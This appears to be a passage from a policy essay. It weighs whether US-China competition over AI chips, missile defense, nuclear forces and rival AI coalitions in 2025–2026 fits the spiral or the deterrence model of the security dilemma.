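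China's spending on its own chip industry is harder to attribute to the controls, because it was already growing before the October 2022 controls. The state's main semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second, so the controls may have sped up the growth.

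If China were content to follow the leader, it would also buy whatever chips it could get. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington will license, because China was building its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent has a political interest in saying that his government's restrictions don't hurt American sales. If he is right, though, Beijing was willing to accept worse chips for a time to end its dependence on American ones. A government would do this if it feared being cut off, or if it was preparing to exploit its independence later.

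### Missile defense and China's nuclear build-up

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and later placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. American governments said for years that the interceptors were meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea, and that the United States relied on the threat of retaliation to deter China.

Chinese planners still had reason to worry. Suppose China had 100 warheads that could reach the United States and an American first strike destroyed 90 of them. The defenders could fire four interceptors at each of the remaining ten. If each interceptor had an even chance of hitting, on average fewer than one warhead would get through. If China had 400 warheads and lost the same share, 40 would remain. The defenders could fire four interceptors at only 11 of them, so about 30 would get through. A modest missile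 defense therefore threatens a small force far more than a large one, at least if the United States strikes first.

China has since expanded its nuclear force. In 2020 the Pentagon put the number of Chinese warheads in the low 200s. In 2021 American researchers studying satellite images found large fields of new missile silos in China's western desert, and the Pentagon later counted more than 300 silos in three fields. China now has more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek (2026), *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

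In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, later called Golden Dome. This time the order named attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries as well as smaller ones. China and Russia said the shield would upset the balance between offense and defense and turn space into a battlefield, according to Daily Pakistan.

Missile defense alone does not explain the timing of China's nuclear expansion. China expanded slowly for more than 15 years after the American withdrawal from the treaty, and it had built most of the silos before anyone proposed Golden Dome. In "The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma" (2023), Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan offered a fuller explanation, based largely on Chinese military writings, in which each side responded to the other across different kinds of weapon. China's growing conventional forces led the United States to rely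 more on precise conventional weapons, missile defense and limited nuclear options. Chinese strategists then came to doubt that their small nuclear force would survive an attack, and concluded that Washington had become readier to use nuclear weapons in a limited way.

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gave a more political explanation in a 2024 study. He too described Chinese leaders as insecure, but he argued that they see a large arsenal as a symbol of power that will make Washington accept China's rise, and that they have not worked out in detail what the extra weapons are for. A third explanation is that China wants the weapons to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, an aim that Beijing would call defensive but Taipei would not.

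Beijing's refusal to join nuclear reduction talks with Washington and Moscow fits all three. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports China's standing argument that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. At Shenzhen in November 2026, the three leaders promised a dialogue about nuclear risks but set no date. Of the five cases, the nuclear build-up best supports the spiral model, because missile defense weakens China's deterrent in a way outside analysts can calculate. It is also the most worrying precedent for a consortium, because China still planned against what the allies' shield could become, despite their stated purpose for it.

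### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the only one of the five that concerns AI as a whole. Representatives of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Evertiq's *US launches "Pax Silica" initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) lists its aims, which include protecting sensitive technologies and reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance as leverage. The State Department said it was not trying to isolate any one country, but the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard headlined its report *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025).

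On November 15, 2026, the United States signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the State Department's announcement and the text. The signatories treat economic security as a basis of national security and call protecting key technologies and infrastructure a shared task. They resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department proposes five, on subjects such as supply chains and the security of advanced AI. The text does not name China. According to Tseng, it defines sensitive technologies partly by the military, intelligence or economic advantage that "hostile actors" would gain from them.

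The declaration does not create a laboratory or a joint training run. Five of MacAskill's nine founders signed it, but the Netherlands, which makes the machines a consortium would most need, did not.

The Chinese foreign ministry replied the next day, when a reporter asked about the declaration. Spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive groupings. Asked whether Xi Jinping would raise the declaration with Trump that week, she said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting.

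Her answer contained almost nothing new. In July a colleague had opposed ideological lines and technological blockades, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). In September the defense minister, Dong Jun, urged countries to oppose exclusive blocs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026). If the declaration had greatly alarmed Beijing, the foreign ministry would probably have said something stronger than its usual line.

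Beijing spoke more strongly about another measure the same week. On November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers now need a license if a data center anywhere will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

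China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed new US restrictions on AI chips and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

Within two days, Washington signed an agreement that excluded China and imposed a rule that restricted its access to computing power. Beijing threatened retaliation only over the rule. Because so much else was the same, this suggests that China minds being denied computing power much more than being left out of an agreement, though the rule was also more specific and easier to respond to. If the pattern holds, China would react less to a consortium's membership than to the size of its training runs and the terms on which outsiders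 could buy chips.

China also showed restraint in its threat to cut off mineral exports. On November 24, after the Shenzhen summit, it extended its suspension of the mineral ban to January 27, 2027. A Chinese trade researcher called this goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension was for only two months and would end at about the same time as the tariff truce. Beijing also kept its ban on sales to the American military. This behavior fits both a frightened government trying not to make things worse and a patient bargainer keeping the threat available.

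### Whether the World AI Cooperation Organization is a response

On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that will have its headquarters in the city. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization in July 2025, more than four months before Pax Silica began, so the proposal did not originate as a response to Pax Silica.

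Li's proposal could still be a response to something earlier. When Li made it, Washington had been restricting chip exports to China for almost three years. The Trump administration had published an AI plan three days before, which called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. But three days is too short a time to plan an international organization, and China had been seeking a larger role in AI governance since at least 2023.

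What China offers the members says more about its purpose than the dates do. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) lists the pledges Xi made at the accompanying conference:

- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training programs and seminars over five years
- centers for applying AI, set up with regional groups such as the African Union
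- an AI-based weather warning system for 30 countries

This would win China friends, and perhaps customers for its AI, but it would not replace the chips China has lost or bring AGI closer. Both models predict that Beijing would court countries outside the allied group, so WAICO offers little evidence for choosing between them. A large country might also court other countries for reasons unrelated to the United States.

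The American response fits Herz's circle more easily. In August 2026, reporters asked Beijing about accounts that the United States planned to send a letter to the signatories of a US-backed statement on AI. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) reports that the letter would warn them against joining initiatives whose requirements Washington considered incompatible with its own. China said it opposed making countries take sides. If the accounts are correct, each government now sees the other's grouping as a reason to tighten its own.

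### The AI talks of 2026

Alongside these disputes, Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time.

Trump and Xi met first in Beijing in May, a month after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. On the flight home, Trump said they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Bessent said the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) quotes both remarks. The two governments signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

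Before the second meeting, in Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Xi said publicly at the White House that AI must remain "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). They agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes Trump refusing to slow down or share technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

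ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on November 10 that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His wording resembles descriptions of the spiral model. The incident channel was not yet working when the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

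The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about their content or timing. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that position. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump also repeated that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

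China was willing to talk while Washington tightened the chip controls, as the deterrence model predicts. Supporters of a strong allied lead could say that pressure led Beijing to negotiate. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China in the Biden White House, thinks Beijing is negotiating to get chips. He told reporters in May that in the earlier talks under Biden, the Chinese side had shown little interest in shared risks and wanted above all to catch up. Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis makes a similar point about the November summit in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, saying China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls".

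But the order of events does not fit this account very well. Xi had already listed AI among the subjects for joint work in October 2025, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). He was not in an obviously weak position then, because the rare-earth controls had just shown how much China could hurt the United States. Between September and November 2026, Trump changed his public position on guardrails, while Xi said much the same throughout. Trump may have changed his position because of domestic dangers, such as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and the technology outages that KJZZ mentions. He had also just lost the midterm elections and wanted a successful trip.

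A shared fear of AI itself would explain the talks without either model. Both governments would then want an incident channel however much they distrusted each other, just as Washington and Moscow wanted a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. In the talks so far, neither side has given up anything substantial, so a greedy government could take part as easily as a security seeker. The talks would be better evidence of motives if they led to a limit that one side would gain by breaking.

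On December 1, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denied that Washington was pursuing the "strangulation of China", while insisting on a favorable balance of power in the region. He thought the Chinese understood that "these guys are not trying to put their hands around our throats", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Chinese foreign ministry had accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. Colby may be right about what Chinese officials believe in private, but he was assuming that a rival knows one's intentions are good, and Jervis traced many spirals to that assumption.

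### The dispute over US-China rivalry as a security dilemma

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether the wider rivalry is a security dilemma. Thomas Christensen's article "China, the U.S.-Japan Alliance, and the Security Dilemma in East Asia" (1999) argued that it could be a severe one because buying only defenses, which Jervis proposed as a way for a state to calm its rival, fails over Taiwan. Chinese leaders believe that the threat of force keeps Taiwan from declaring independence, so they regard their missiles as protecting the status quo. They would see a missile shield for Taiwan as help for a breakaway province. By the same reasoning, an allied AI that only defended Taiwan's networks could alarm Beijing as much as one built for attack.

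Christensen also found that Chinese analysts distrusted Japan more than they distrusted the United States. They could tolerate the US-Japan alliance as long as it kept Japan from becoming a major military power by itself, but they feared an alliance that encouraged Japan to do more militarily. Japan would be a founder of MacAskill's consortium, with access to a kill switch. Beijing might be glad that Japan was not building AGI alone, or might see the project as another step in Japan's return to military power.

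In "Is China a Status Quo Power?" (2003), Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether China wanted to change the international order. He looked at how much it took part in international institutions, whether it followed their rules, and whether it was trying to build a coalition against American power. He found that China had become much more involved in these institutions and was not clearly balancing against the United States, so the evidence did not justify calling it a revisionist state. If he was right, pressure on China was likely to create the hostility it was meant to contain. But his evidence came from before Xi took power and China built military bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea.

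In "Racing toward Tragedy?" (2014), Adam Liff and John Ikenberry concluded that the security dilemma was an important driver of military competition between China and its neighbors, though not the only one. The neighbors were arming partly because China's forces were growing while its aims remained unclear, and Beijing's secrecy about its military added to their fear. On this account, China could ease some of that fear by being more open, whatever the allies did. David Kang, a political scientist, doubted that there was much of an arms race, because most East Asian countries were spending no larger a share of national income on defense than before.

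Two recent studies used Chinese political texts to find out what the leadership wants and reached opposite conclusions. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that the Communist Party has pursued a strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan disputed this kind of view in "What Does China Want?" (2025). They studied some 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concluded that China is a status quo power with limited aims, concerned mostly with stability at home.

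Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. The 2025 study relies on texts the party published, and a government with larger ambitions would also use modest language in public. Doshi uses internal speeches and memoirs as well, but he has to infer one consistent plan from documents written over several decades by leaders who faced different problems.

Doshi's history also complicates the case for greed. He dates the strategy to between 1989 and 1991, when the Tiananmen Square protests, the Gulf War and the fall of the Soviet Union convinced the party that the United States threatened its survival. At first the party tried only to blunt American power, but it adopted wider aims after the 2008 financial crisis, when it judged that the United States had weakened. A state that seeks primacy partly because it is afraid is closer to Glaser's insecure greedy state than to either adversary Jervis described.
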